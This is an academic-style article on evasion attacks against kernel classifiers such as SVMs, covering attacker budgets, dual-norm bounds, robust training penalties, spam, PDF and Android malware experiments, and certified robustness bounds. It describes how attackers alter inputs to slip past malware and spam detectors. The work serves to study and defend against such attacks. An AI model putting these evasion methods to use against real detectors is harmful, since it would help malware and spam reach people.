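# Robustness of kernel classifiers to evasion attacks, near the training data and far from it

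## Kernel classifiers, evasion attacks and the attacker's budget

A kernel classifier is a machine-learning model that labels an input by measuring its similarity to stored training examples. The best-known kind is the support vector machine (SVM), a method for separating two classes that Vladimir Vapnik and colleagues developed into its present form in the 1990s. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) count SVMs among the most successful learning methods for spam filtering, network intrusion detection and malware detection. In each of these applications, someone benefits from getting a bad input past the classifier. For example, a spammer who suspects that the word "cheap" counts against a message can write "che4p" instead.

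Standard training assumes that the inputs a classifier receives in use follow the same distribution as the training data, and an attacker deliberately breaks that assumption. An attacker can exploit either of two properties that ordinary test accuracy doesn't measure: how quickly the score changes when an input moves a short way from its starting point, and what score the classifier gives to inputs that resemble nothing in the training data.

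Research on evasion attacks predates the current interest in neural networks. Biggio and Roli (2018), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, date its start to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get a spam message past a linear filter. Kernel methods later lost popularity to deep networks. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, trace the renewed interest in them to results showing that kernel machines approximate neural networks in certain regimes.

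### The decision function

A two-class classifier computes a real number for each input and reads the class off its sign. By the usual convention in security work, a positive score means "malicious" and a negative score means "legitimate". For a kernel classifier the score is

g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b.

Here the xᵢ are training examples, k is the kernel (a function that measures the similarity of two inputs), each αᵢ is a coefficient learned in training, and the constant b is the bias. The function g is called the decision function. A training example with a non-zero coefficient is a support vector. All other training examples drop out of the sum, so deleting them does not change any predictions.

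In an SVM, malicious support vectors have positive coefficients and legitimate ones have negative coefficients. An input close to many malicious support vectors gets a high score because their terms are positive. Many texts, including Biggio and colleagues', keep αᵢ non-negative and multiply it by the label yᵢ = ±1. Russu (2017), *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, uses the signed form for kernel machines, in which the coefficient already includes the label.

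### How training sets the coefficients

A linear SVM scores an input x as g(x) = w·x + b, where w is a vector of feature weights. The inputs with g(x) = 0 form a hyperplane. Usually many hyperplanes would separate the two classes, and the SVM uses the one with the widest margin, the empty band between the classes. If w is scaled so that the nearest examples score exactly +1 and −1, the margin is 2/‖w‖ wide, so the widest margin has the smallest ‖w‖.

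Real data overlap, and some examples have to fall inside the band or on the wrong side of it. Training allows this at a price. It minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ g(xᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0,

where ξᵢ measures how far example i falls short of its side of the margin. The cost C sets the exchange rate. A large C makes training work hard to fit every example, while a small C accepts more violations in return for a wider margin.

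The solution has the form w = Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ, and its signed coefficients obey two conditions:

|αᵢ| ≤ C for every i, and Σᵢ αᵢ = 0.

The first is a cap on the weight that any one training example can have. Examples beyond the margin on their own side get a coefficient of zero, examples exactly on the margin generally get something between zero and the cap, and examples that violate the margin sit at the cap. (Biggio and colleagues reserve "support vector" for the ones on the margin and call the violators "error vectors". The wider sense, any non-zero coefficient, is the more convenient one here.)

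The second condition comes from choosing b to minimize the training objective. At the best b, a small shift in either direction cannot lower the objective, so the positive and negative coefficients must sum to zero. Suppose a spam filter has ten malicious support vectors at the cap and forty legitimate ones. The coefficients of the forty must then sum to −10C, though they can differ from one another.

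Training also sets b, but security engineers often replace that value. Russu adjusts b to reach a chosen false-positive rate, the share of legitimate inputs that raise an alarm, and reports results at 1%. Biggio and colleagues use 0.5% in their tests on malicious PDF files. Changing b adds the same amount to every score and leaves the coefficients unchanged, so it has the same effect as moving the classifier's alarm threshold.

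### Kernels, feature space and the function norm

Both the training problem and the decision function can be written so that the inputs appear only in inner products such as xᵢ·xⱼ. Replacing every inner product with k(xᵢ, xⱼ) turns the linear method into a nonlinear one. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*, define a kernel as a function for which k(x, z) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(z)⟩, where Φ maps each input into a feature space. The classifier is linear in the feature space, but its boundary can be nonlinear in the original input space.

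For example, take inputs with two coordinates and the kernel (x·z)². Expanding the square gives the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(z), where Φ(x) = (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²). The equation x₁² + x₂² = r² defines a circle in the input plane, but in feature space it defines a flat plane, where the first and third coordinates add up to r². A linear classifier in feature space can therefore have a circular boundary in input space. The kernel gives the inner products without computing Φ, which matters because some kernels have feature spaces with infinitely many dimensions.

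A symmetric function k is a valid kernel exactly when it is positive definite, meaning that Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) is nonnegative for all inputs xᵢ and real numbers cᵢ. The discussion below uses four kernels.

| Kernel | k(x, z) | As z moves away from x |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | x·z | can grow or fall without limit |
| Polynomial | (x·z + c)^p | can grow without limit, faster for larger p |
| Gaussian (RBF) | exp(−γ‖x − z‖²), with the ℓ2 norm | falls from 1 towards 0, slowly at first |
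| Laplacian | exp(−γ‖x − z‖) | falls from 1 towards 0, fastest at the start |

Only the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels measure similarity in the everyday sense, since doubling z doubles x·z without making z any more like x. With γ = 1, the Gaussian kernel gives a higher similarity than the Laplacian at distances below 1 and a lower one at distances above 1. Two inputs at distance 0.1 have a Gaussian similarity of 0.990 and a Laplacian similarity of 0.905. At distance 1 both equal 0.368, and at distance 3 the Gaussian is about 0.0001 while the Laplacian is 0.050.

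The parameter γ controls the width of the kernel, the distance over which similarity fades. A large γ means a narrow kernel. Hofmann and colleagues write the Gaussian with a length scale σ instead, as exp(−‖x − z‖²/(2σ²)), so γ = 1/(2σ²). The definition of the Laplacian kernel varies between papers. Russu, Biggio and colleagues use the ℓ1 distance, the sum of absolute differences. Yadav and colleagues take theirs from the Matérn family, whose kernels depend on the ordinary ℓ2 distance. The two versions respond differently to the same change of input, so results for one do not automatically apply to the other.

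A kernel also supplies a measure of how large a decision function is. Write f for the decision function without its bias, f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ). Its function norm is the square root of

‖f‖² = Σᵢⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

For the linear kernel this is ‖w‖. For any other kernel it is the length of the weight vector in feature space, so an SVM with a kernel minimises ½‖f‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ, and a wide margin again means a small norm. The functions that a kernel can build in this way, together with their limits, form its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS, and many papers call the function norm the RKHS norm. *Positive Definite Kernels in Machine Learning* (2009) points out that the kernel determines the norm. A norm of 5 therefore means something different under a wide kernel than under a narrow one.

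The norm is useful because it limits the score. Hofmann and colleagues derive the inequality

|f(x)| ≤ √k(x, x) · ‖f‖

from the fact that f(x) is itself an inner product, between f and the function k(·, x). For the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels k(x, x) = 1, and so no input anywhere can push f above ‖f‖ or below −‖f‖. The linear kernel has √k(x, x) = ‖x‖, which puts no ceiling on the score unless something else bounds the input.

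SVM training is only one way to get a function of this form. By the representer theorem, minimising any loss on the training examples plus an increasing penalty on the function norm gives a weighted sum of kernels centred on those examples. Yadav and colleagues train such machines with the SVM's loss, the logistic loss and the squared loss (kernel ridge regression). They leave out the bias term, which removes the condition Σᵢ αᵢ = 0. With the squared loss, a coefficient's sign no longer always matches its example's class, because a malicious example whose score exceeds its target of +1 gets a negative coefficient. Arguments that rely on the SVM's coefficients therefore need rechecking before anyone applies them to the other machines.

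### Evasion and the budget

An evasion attack changes an input at test time so that the classifier assigns it the wrong class. (Poisoning, by contrast, tampers with the training data and so alters g itself.) The attacker starts from a malicious input x with a positive score and looks for a changed input x′ that solves

minimise g(x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The number ε is the attacker's budget. Evasion is possible within this budget if the minimum is negative, and impossible if it is zero or higher. The minimum can be hard to find when g is nonlinear, so a failed attack does not prove that evasion is impossible.

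Biggio and colleagues assume the attacker seeks the lowest score, and so the most confident wrong answer, even though any negative score gets the input through. They do so because a defender can easily stop an input that only just slips under the threshold by moving the threshold slightly. In the stricter of their two settings, the attacker also knows g exactly, which overstates what most spammers know but gives a worst case.

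Yadav and colleagues count a change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε as adversarial if it changes the predicted class, a definition that fits any number of classes. They let the attacker alter test inputs from every class, whereas the security studies usually let the attacker alter only malicious ones. The two conventions give different error rates for the same classifier.

The budget represents whatever discourages the attacker from making large changes. A spam message with too many altered words no longer works as an advertisement, and a PDF file with too much padding takes longer to transmit and infects fewer machines. There are often other constraints too. Pixel values must stay within their range. In a PDF, adding an object is easy but removing one may corrupt the file, so Biggio and colleagues let their attacker increase keyword counts but not reduce them.

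How to measure the size of a change is a separate and important choice. Three norms are common. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all features, the ℓ2 norm takes the square root of the sum of their squares, and the ℓ∞ norm takes the largest single change. For example, an image of a handwritten digit with 28 × 28 pixels has 784 features, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

| Change to the image | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
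|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twenty pixels go from black to white | 20 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Every pixel changes by 0.1 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

An ℓ1 budget of 20 allows flipping one pixel or twenty, but not the faint change to the whole image. An ℓ2 budget of 3 allows the faint change but not the twenty flipped pixels. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 rules out even one flipped pixel. This is why Russu calls ℓ1 attacks sparse and ℓ2 attacks dense. Sparse attacks leave salt-and-pepper specks on the image, while dense ones leave a slight blur that people find harder to notice.

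The budgets in published experiments are of this order. Biggio and colleagues, disguising a 3 as a 7, allow a total change of 5,000 grey levels, with each pixel ranging from 0 to 255. That is 19.6 on the scale of the table, or roughly twenty flipped pixels. Russu shows digits under a sparse (ℓ1) budget of 3,000 grey levels, which would flip about twelve pixels, and under a dense (ℓ2) budget of 250, which comes to about nine grey levels per pixel if the attacker spreads it evenly. The smaller number does not make the dense attack weaker, because the two budgets are measured in different norms. On an image with 784 pixels, the ℓ1 size of a change can be up to 28 times its ℓ2 size, and the ℓ2 size up to 28 times its ℓ∞ size.

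The choice is more obvious for a spam filter. If each feature records whether a certain word is present, the ℓ1 size of a change is the number of words the spammer adds or removes, which is a fair measure of the effort involved. An ℓ∞ budget would be useless here, because any budget below 1 rules out every change and a budget of 1 lets the spammer rewrite the entire message.

### Security evaluation curves

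Any single value of ε is somewhat arbitrary, because the defender rarely knows how much an attacker is willing to change an input. The usual remedy is to repeat the attack with increasing budgets and plot the detection rate, the share of malicious inputs that the classifier still catches, against the budget. Biggio and Roli call the result a security evaluation curve. The curve starts at the ordinary detection rate, where the budget is zero. If the attacker always finds the minimum, the curve can only fall or stay level as the budget grows, because a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does.

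Ideally, accuracy declines slowly as the attacker's budget grows. Biggio and Roli sketch two hypothetical classifiers whose accuracy curves cross. One is more accurate when there is no attack but loses its lead as the attack grows stronger. Which classifier is better depends on the expected budget, so it can't be determined from accuracy on clean data.

Such a curve means little unless the false-positive rate is held fixed, because a filter that flags everything has perfect detection at any budget. Russu therefore plots detection at 1% false positives. Biggio and colleagues instead plot the share of malicious PDFs that get through, at 0.5% false positives and for budgets from 0 to 50 added keywords, averaged over five random splits of 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files. Yadav and colleagues report robust accuracy, the share of all test inputs still classified correctly under attack. All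 these curves overstate robustness to the extent that the attack misses evading inputs that exist.

### A classifier with two support vectors

Most of the effects at issue already appear in a classifier small enough to work out by hand. Let the input be a single number and the kernel k(x, z) = exp(−|x − z|), the Laplacian with γ = 1. In one dimension the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms coincide, so the budget is just a distance. Put a malicious support vector at 0 with α = +1 and a legitimate one at 2 with α = −1. Then

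g(x) = exp(−|x|) − exp(−|x − 2|) + b.

With b = 0 the scores at the three obvious places are

- g(0) = 1 − e⁻² ≈ 0.865,
- g(1) = e⁻¹ − e⁻¹ = 0,
- g(2) = e⁻² − 1 ≈ −0.865.

An SVM trained on these two examples with C = 1 would find these coefficients. C caps their absolute values at 1. Without the cap, training would raise both to about 1.16 in absolute value, so that the two scores reached +1 and −1. The coefficients sum to zero, as they must. The squared function norm is 1 + 1 − 2e⁻² ≈ 1.73, so the norm is about 1.32, well above the largest score that the function attains.

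An attacker who starts at 0 lowers the score most by moving right. A budget of 0.5 is enough to lower the score to 0.383, a budget of 1 is enough to reach the boundary exactly, and any larger budget is enough to evade the classifier. The score is lowest at 2, where the legitimate example lies, so a budget above 2 gives the attacker no further advantage.

Three malicious test inputs at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 give a complete but crude security evaluation curve. The classifier catches all three up to a budget of 0.5, two up to 1, one up to 1.5, and none after that. A defender can shift this curve by raising the bias b. Setting b = 0.3 moves the boundary between the two support vectors from 1 to about 1.40, so each drop in the curve occurs at a budget about 0.40 larger. However, the classifier then raises a false alarm for every legitimate input between 1 and 1.40. Raising b also raises the score far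 from both support vectors, where the exponentials are close to zero and the score is almost equal to b.

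## The linear case: how a bounded change moves the score

For a linear classifier, g(x) = w·x + b, the attacker's problem has an exact solution. Changing x to x + δ changes the score by w·δ, wherever x lies and whatever b is. The damage therefore depends only on how far w·δ can fall within the budget. If the budget limits the ℓ1 norm, then

|w·δ| ≤ Σⱼ |wⱼ| |δⱼ| ≤ maxⱼ |wⱼ| · Σⱼ |δⱼ| = ‖w‖∞ · ‖δ‖₁.

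This is one case of Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖* · ‖δ‖. Here ‖w‖* is the dual norm of w, the largest value that w·z takes over all z with ‖z‖ ≤ 1. Because the dual norm is itself a maximum, some change of size ε always reaches the bound. The lowest score within a budget ε is exactly

g(x) − ε‖w‖*.

| Norm of the budget | Dual norm of w | Worst change of size ε |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 (dense attack) | ‖w‖₂ | moves each feature in proportion to its weight |
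| ℓ1 (sparse attack) | ‖w‖∞ | spends everything on the feature with the largest absolute weight |
| ℓ∞ | ‖w‖₁ | moves every feature by ε, against the sign of its weight |

The distance from an input x to the boundary is |g(x)|/‖w‖*, the absolute value of the score divided by the dual norm of the weights. No change smaller than this can alter the predicted class, but some change just over this size can. A distance within which no change can alter the predicted class is called a certified radius. Multiplying w and b by ten multiplies both the score and the norm by ten and leaves the radius the same, so a small norm helps only if the scores are not proportionally small.

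The classifier g(x) = 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 4 gives a malicious input at (2, 2) a score of 10. The dual norm of w = (4, 3) is 5 for a dense attack, 4 for a sparse one and 7 for an ℓ∞ attack. A dense attacker reaches the boundary by moving a distance of 2, to (0.4, 0.8). A sparse attacker reaches it by lowering only x₁, by 2.5, and an ℓ∞ attacker by lowering both features by 1.43. The table adds two other classifiers with the same bias that also give this input a score of 10.

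| Weights | ℓ1 radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.43 |
| (3.5, 3.5) | 2.86 | 2.02 | 1.43 |
| (7, 0) | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 |

With two features, spreading the weight evenly doubles the sparse radius compared with putting it all on one feature, and this is the largest gain possible. For a spam filter that uses 200 words as features, the radius can grow by a factor of 200.

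Limits on the features help the defender a little more. If x₁ cannot go below zero, the sparse attacker against w = (4, 3) can lower it by only 2 and must also lower x₂ by 0.67, for a total change of 2.67 instead of 2.5. If every feature is binary, K changes lower the score by at most the sum of the K largest absolute weights.

Tests with random noise badly underestimate how far an attacker can move the score. A change of ℓ2 size ε in a random direction typically moves it by about ε‖w‖₂/√d, where d is the number of features. On an image with 784 pixels, the worst change of the same size moves the score about 28 times as far.

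### Training against the attacker's norm

A training example on the SVM's margin lies at an ℓ2 distance of 1/‖w‖₂ from the decision boundary, which is half the margin's width. Standard SVM training penalises ‖w‖₂, so it already offers some protection against dense attacks. For sparse attacks, the bound suggests penalising ‖w‖∞ instead.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, reached the same pairing of norms from the training problem. They imagined an adversary who may shift the training examples by δ₁, …, δₘ, subject to a total budget Σᵢ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c, and who wants the training loss to be as large as possible. The loss is the SVM's hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yᵢg(xᵢ)), which equals the shortfall ξᵢ at the optimum. They proved that choosing w and b to minimise the loss under this adversary is equivalent to minimising

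c‖w‖* + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

on the unshifted data. Regularisation and protection against bounded shifts are then the same thing. An ℓ2 budget gives the standard SVM, whose squared penalty only changes the exchange rate between the two terms. An ℓ1 budget gives an ℓ∞ penalty, and an ℓ∞ budget gives an ℓ1 penalty.

The proof needs the training data to be non-separable, meaning that every hyperplane misclassifies at least one example. For any w and b, a misclassified example already has a positive loss, which rises by one for each unit its score moves the wrong way. An adversary who spends the whole budget on that example adds c‖w‖* to the total. Splitting the budget can't add more, because no example's loss rises faster than its score moves. If the data are separable, some hyperplanes leave every example beyond the margin, and the adversary must use part of the budget before causing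 any loss, so the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the worst case.

The other condition, that all examples share one budget, matters more for evasion. Earlier work on robust classification gave each example a budget of its own. Xu and colleagues object that m examples with a budget of c each can shift by mc in total, which can make the penalty m times as large and the classifier far too cautious. This is a good objection if the shifts are noise, since noise is unlikely to push every example in the worst direction at once. But an evasion attacker does push every malicious input in the worst direction, with a fresh budget for each. Under a budget of ε per example, the worst loss of example i is

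max(0, 1 − yᵢg(xᵢ) + ε‖w‖*),

which contains the same dual norm but isn't a fixed penalty added to the ordinary loss. So the theorem is a good guide to which norm to penalise, and a weaker guide to how heavily. (Its extension to kernels puts the shifts in feature space, where they no longer correspond directly to an attacker's changes to the input.)

The theorem also treats both classes alike, although only malicious inputs change in an evasion attack. Katsumata and Takeda (2015), in *Robust Cost Sensitive Support Vector Machine*, let the size of the possible shift vary between examples and showed that this amounts to penalizing the examples' losses differently. They applied the result to data sets in which one class is much rarer than the other. Russu adapted it for security, replacing the single penalty C with one penalty for errors on malicious examples and another for errors on legitimate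 ones.

Unequal costs tend to move the boundary away from the malicious class, which also raises the false-positive rate. If the defender resets b to restore the original rate, this undoes any parallel shift of the boundary. For a linear classifier, unequal costs can then help only by improving the direction of w.

### Experiments on digits, spam and PDF files

Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016) tested these predictions in *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* by comparing the standard SVM with an infinity-norm SVM, which minimises ‖w‖∞ plus the hinge loss. The infinity-norm SVM's weights tend to be equal in absolute value because only the largest counts towards the penalty, so training can raise the others to the same size without increasing the penalty. Training this SVM is also a linear programming problem, which is simpler than the standard SVM's quadratic one.

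In Russu's digit task, the classifier had to tell handwritten 9s, treated as the malicious class, from 8s. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of about 70,000 digits. Each run used 500 images of each digit, half for training and half for testing. The spam task used 2,500 spam and 2,500 legitimate emails from the TREC 2007 collection, with the presence or absence of 200 words as features. The attacker knew the classifier exactly. Because the classifiers were linear, the attack could find the true minimum score, so the curves don't overstate robustness. Russu chose the costs by weighing detection without an attack against detection under simulated attacks, and averaged the results over five runs.

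Detection rates at 1% false positives followed the pattern the dual-norm bound predicts. As the attack budget grew, the infinity-norm SVM's detection rate fell much less than the standard SVM's under sparse attacks on both digits and spam. Under dense attacks on digits, the standard SVM's detection rate fell less. The scores of one manipulated 9 show the same reversal, with a negative score meaning that the attack succeeded. After a sparse attack with a budget of 3,000 grey levels, the 9 scored −0.216 under the standard SVM and 0.112 under the infinity-norm SVM. After a dense attack with a budget of 250, it scored 0.213 under the standard SVM and −0.163 under the infinity-norm SVM. Unequal costs raised all four scores but changed none of their signs.

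Russu and colleagues report that both the choice of penalty and the unequal costs improve linear classifiers, but in the thesis the unequal costs help only slightly. This small effect fits the argument about resetting b.

The digit results have two weaknesses. At a 1% false-positive rate on 250 legitimate test images, the threshold in any one run depends on only two or three images. Also, 500 training images with 784 features are probably separable, and the exact equivalence of Xu and colleagues doesn't hold for separable data. The dual-norm bound holds whether or not the data are separable, so it explains the result better.

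Even weights have a price. A classifier that gives every feature a non-zero weight has to store and compute all of them, which is awkward on a phone or an embedded device. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, proposed a compromise, the octagonal penalty

(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞, with ρ between 0 and 1.

With two features, weight vectors with the same penalty form an octagon. The ℓ1 part pushes the weights of weak features to zero, and the ℓ∞ part evens out the remaining weights. The comparison covers this penalty, three pure penalties, and the elastic net, which mixes ℓ1 and squared ℓ2. Evenness is ‖w‖₁/(d‖w‖∞), which is 100% when all absolute weights are equal. The table combines these measurements, as Russu reports them, with the scores of a single manipulated 9.

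| Penalty | PDF: zero weights / evenness | Spam: zero weights / evenness | Score of the 9, sparse attack (2,000) | Score of the 9, dense attack (250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 (standard SVM) | 0% / 47% | 0% / 37% | −0.19 | 0.24 |
| ℓ∞ | 0% / 100% | 4% / 96% | 1.1 | −0.84 |
| ℓ1 | 91% / 2% | 86% / 4% | −4.2 | −0.083 |
| Elastic net | 55% / 13% | 67% / 6% | −0.68 | 1.8 |
| Octagonal | 69% / 29% | 12% / 88% | 0.032 | −0.11 |

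Only the signs of the scores are comparable between rows, since each classifier has its own scale. The classifiers with the ℓ∞ and octagonal penalties still classify the digit correctly after sparse attacks, and those with the ℓ2 and elastic-net penalties do so after dense attacks. The classifier with the ℓ1 penalty misclassifies the digit in both cases, though nobody tested it against ℓ∞ attacks, for which the ℓ1 penalty is the right match.

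On the full PDF and spam test sets, where all attacks were sparse, the infinity-norm SVM was the most secure. The octagonal SVM came reasonably close with far fewer non-zero weights on the PDF data. On the spam data, only 12% of its weights were zero. The researchers had given evenness twice as much importance there when tuning the classifiers, and the result was close to a plain infinity-norm SVM.

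On the PDF data, the octagonal SVM was more secure than the standard SVM, although its weights were less even. Demontis and colleagues explain that their attacker could only add keywords to a PDF, while the evenness measure covers changes in both directions. An attacker who can only increase features cannot lower the score through features with positive weights, so the bound on the fall in the score becomes ε times the size of the most negative weight. A defender who knows that attackers can only add should limit the size of the negative weights and can leave the positive ones larger.

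### A weight cap for Android malware

The largest of these tests was on Drebin, an Android malware detector light enough to run on a phone. Drebin describes an app by yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests and the system calls in its code, and scores the app with a linear SVM. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) kept the SVM's usual training problem but set a lower and an upper limit on every weight. The limits act much like an additional ℓ∞ penalty. They can differ between features, so a defender could allow larger weights on features that are hard to fake, but the experiments used the same two limits for every feature.

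The data comprised 121,329 benign apps and 5,615 malicious ones. In each of ten runs, the classifiers trained on 30,000 apps, using the 10,000 most informative of more than a million features. To find the best attack on such a classifier, the attacker sorts the features by absolute weight and, starting with the largest, adds those with negative weights and removes those with positive weights where possible. Removal is often impossible because an app that no longer requests a permission it needs will stop working. The attacker could therefore remove features only from the code, not from the manifest, which lists an app's permissions and components.

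The standard SVM's detection rate at 1% false positives fell to 60% after an attacker with full knowledge changed two features. With capped weights, the same drop took fifteen changes. Demontis and colleagues call this an improvement of about ten times, but the ratio of these two figures is 7.5. The largest absolute weight averaged about 2.5 in the standard SVM and 0.5 in the capped one. They also tested an older method, averaging 50 SVMs trained on random subsets of the apps and features. This evened out the weights less than capping did, with a largest weight of about 1, and gave less protection.

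The attacks on the standard SVM show how uneven weights can make a classifier easier to evade. The feature changed most often was a call for displaying text messages, which only 2.4% of malware contained. Adding it to an app made the detector score the app as much more benign. When the weights were capped, the attack almost never used this feature.

Without any attack, the capped SVM detected only slightly less malware than the standard one, though it required a dense set of weights. It was still a poor detector under attack, missing 40% of malware after fifteen changes, and the researchers concede that performance against well-informed attackers may be unsatisfying. A stricter version that used only manifest features, which the attacker could not remove, detected significantly less malware even without an attack.

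### The score far from the data

With evenly spread weights, an attacker must change the input more to reach the boundary, but the score can still fall without limit beyond it. Moving an input any distance t in the direction −w/‖w‖₂ lowers its score by t‖w‖₂. In the two-feature example, the point (−100, −100) scores −704. If all the training data lie within a few units of the origin, they provide no evidence about this point, yet the classifier labels it legitimate with a score 70 times as large in absolute value as that of the malicious input at (2, 2).

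Far out along a direction u, the score has the sign of w·u, so opposite directions get opposite labels and half of all directions are labelled legitimate. Changing b shifts the boundary without changing these labels, and choosing another penalty only rotates it. Biggio and colleagues call regions "blind spots" if they contain hardly any data but a classifier still accepts them as legitimate. Every linear classifier with a non-zero w has an unbounded blind spot unless the features are bounded.

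Limits on the features keep the score finite but do not bring the lowest-scoring input closer to real data. In a spam filter with yes-or-no word features, the message with the lowest possible score contains every word with a negative weight and no word with a positive one. No legitimate sender writes such a message. A spammer can move towards it by adding and removing the right words, without imitating real email.

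## Bounds on how far a kernel score can move

A linear score changes at the same rate everywhere, so the dual norm gives its largest drop exactly. A kernel score can fall steeply in one place, stay flat in another and rise again further on, and its minimum within a budget seldom has a formula. A defender can instead look for a floor, a number that the score provably cannot drop below after any change of size at most ε. If the floor is positive, evasion within that budget is impossible. A loose floor, far below the true minimum, certifies less than it could. An invalid floor is worse because it can lie above the true minimum, leaving the defender with a guarantee that an attacker can break.

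### The 2016 bound

Russu and colleagues looked for such a guarantee for Gaussian and Laplacian kernels. In Russu's thesis it takes the form of a limit on the fall Δg = g(x) − g(x′):

Δg ≤ Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) (1 − exp(−γ‖x′ − x‖ₚᵖ)),

with p = 1 for the Laplacian kernel (in its ℓ1 version) and p = 2 for the Gaussian. The attacker's change enters only through its size, which makes the formula easy to use.

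The derivation starts from the exact fall, Σᵢ αᵢ(k(x, xᵢ) − k(x′, xᵢ)). It then uses the triangle inequality to limit how far each similarity can drop,

k(x′, xᵢ) ≥ exp(−γ‖x′ − x‖ₚᵖ) · k(x, xᵢ),

and substitutes this lower limit into every term of the sum. Neither move is safe.

The inequality holds for the Laplacian kernel because the distance from x′ to xᵢ is at most the distance from x′ to x plus the distance from x to xᵢ. It can fail for the Gaussian kernel, which uses squared distances, because these don't obey the triangle inequality. For example, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. With γ = 1, the inequality gives a lower bound of 0.135 on the similarity of 0 and 2, but the true value is 0.018.

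The substitution fails for both kernels when αᵢ is negative, because the term αᵢk(x′, xᵢ) then lowers the score as the similarity rises. Bounding the worst case therefore requires an upper limit on the similarity, not a lower one. In an SVM, this affects every support vector from the legitimate class.

The Laplacian example with two support vectors shows how large the error can be. Moving from the malicious one at 0 to the legitimate one at 2 lowers the score by 1.729. The formula allows a fall of only 0.865 × 0.865 = 0.748. Nor is this an unlucky case. Writing f for the score without its bias, the formula rearranges to

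f(x′) ≥ f(x) · exp(−γ‖x′ − x‖ₚᵖ),

so f could never become negative once it was positive anywhere. With b = 0, no malicious input could ever evade any classifier of this type.

The formula holds for the Laplacian kernel if no coefficient is negative, but an SVM's coefficients sum to zero, so some of them are negative. The formula also holds in the limit of a very large change, where every similarity vanishes and the score approaches b. It does not account for an attacker who moves a sample towards the legitimate data.

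This affects the advice Russu draws from the formula. Russu suggests raising the error cost for legitimate examples, because larger negative coefficients make the sum smaller, but warns that the final coefficients also depend on the data. In a valid bound, however, larger negative coefficients allow the score to fall further. The advice on choosing a kernel comes from the same formula, so it needs separate support.

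### A floor from each support vector separately

Both errors are easy to repair. Write the kernel as κ(r), a decreasing function of the distance r, and let rᵢ be the distance from x to xᵢ. After a change of size at most ε, the ordinary triangle inequality puts the new distance between max(0, rᵢ − ε) and rᵢ + ε. The new similarity therefore lies between κ(rᵢ + ε) and κ(max(0, rᵢ − ε)). A positive coefficient does the defender least good at the low end of this range, and a negative one does most harm at the high end. Adding up the worst cases gives

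g(x′) ≥ b + Σ_{αᵢ>0} αᵢ κ(rᵢ + ε) + Σ_{αᵢ<0} αᵢ κ(max(0, rᵢ − ε)).

For the Gaussian kernel, κ(r) = exp(−γr²), and the triangle inequality is now applied before the distance is squared. The bound depends on the signs of the coefficients, not the class labels, so it also covers kernel ridge regression, where a coefficient's sign can differ from its point's label. The right-hand side never increases as ε grows, so a simple search finds the largest ε that keeps it at zero or above, which is a certified radius.

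With b = −0.2 in the example, the malicious input at 0 scores 0.665. The floor is exp(−ε) − exp(−(2 − ε)) − 0.2, which reaches zero at ε = 0.731. This is also the true distance to the boundary, because moving right by ε takes an attacker ε further from the malicious support vector and ε closer to the legitimate one. The 2016 formula would certify a radius of 1.464, which is the distance to the boundary on the left, where an attacker moves away from both support vectors. That radius is too large, because an attacker who moves right by 1.4 gets a score of −0.50.

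The bound is usually looser than this, since no single change is the worst one for every support vector. Suppose a classifier with a Gaussian kernel (γ = 1) has malicious support vectors at −1 and 1, each with α = 1, and an input at 0. Their contribution to the score is 0.736. Any move of up to 0.5 brings the input closer to one of them and raises the contribution. The termwise floor is only 0.211, because it is calculated as if the input were 1.5 away from both at once, which is impossible. With thousands of support vectors in hundreds of dimensions, the bound can be much looser still.

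If the budget and the kernel measure distance in different norms, the defender also has to convert the budget to the kernel's norm. For a kernel based on ℓ2 distance, an ℓ1 budget needs no correction, since the ℓ2 size of a change never exceeds its ℓ1 size. For an ℓ∞ budget of ε on a 784-pixel image, the bound has to use 28ε. The same factor of 28 applies to a Laplacian kernel based on ℓ1 distance when an attack with an ℓ2 budget spreads its change across all the pixels.

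### A floor from the function norm

A different bound needs no list of distances. Since f(x) is an inner product in feature space, the difference f(x) − f(x′) is one too, between f and k(·, x) − k(·, x′). An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. The squared length of the difference is k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′), which for the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels is 2 − 2k(x, x′). Since the bias cancels,

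|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(2 − 2k(x, x′)).

As x′ moves away, the similarity goes to zero and the bound levels off at √2‖f‖. No change to the input, however large, can move the score further than that, whereas a linear score on unbounded features can move without limit.

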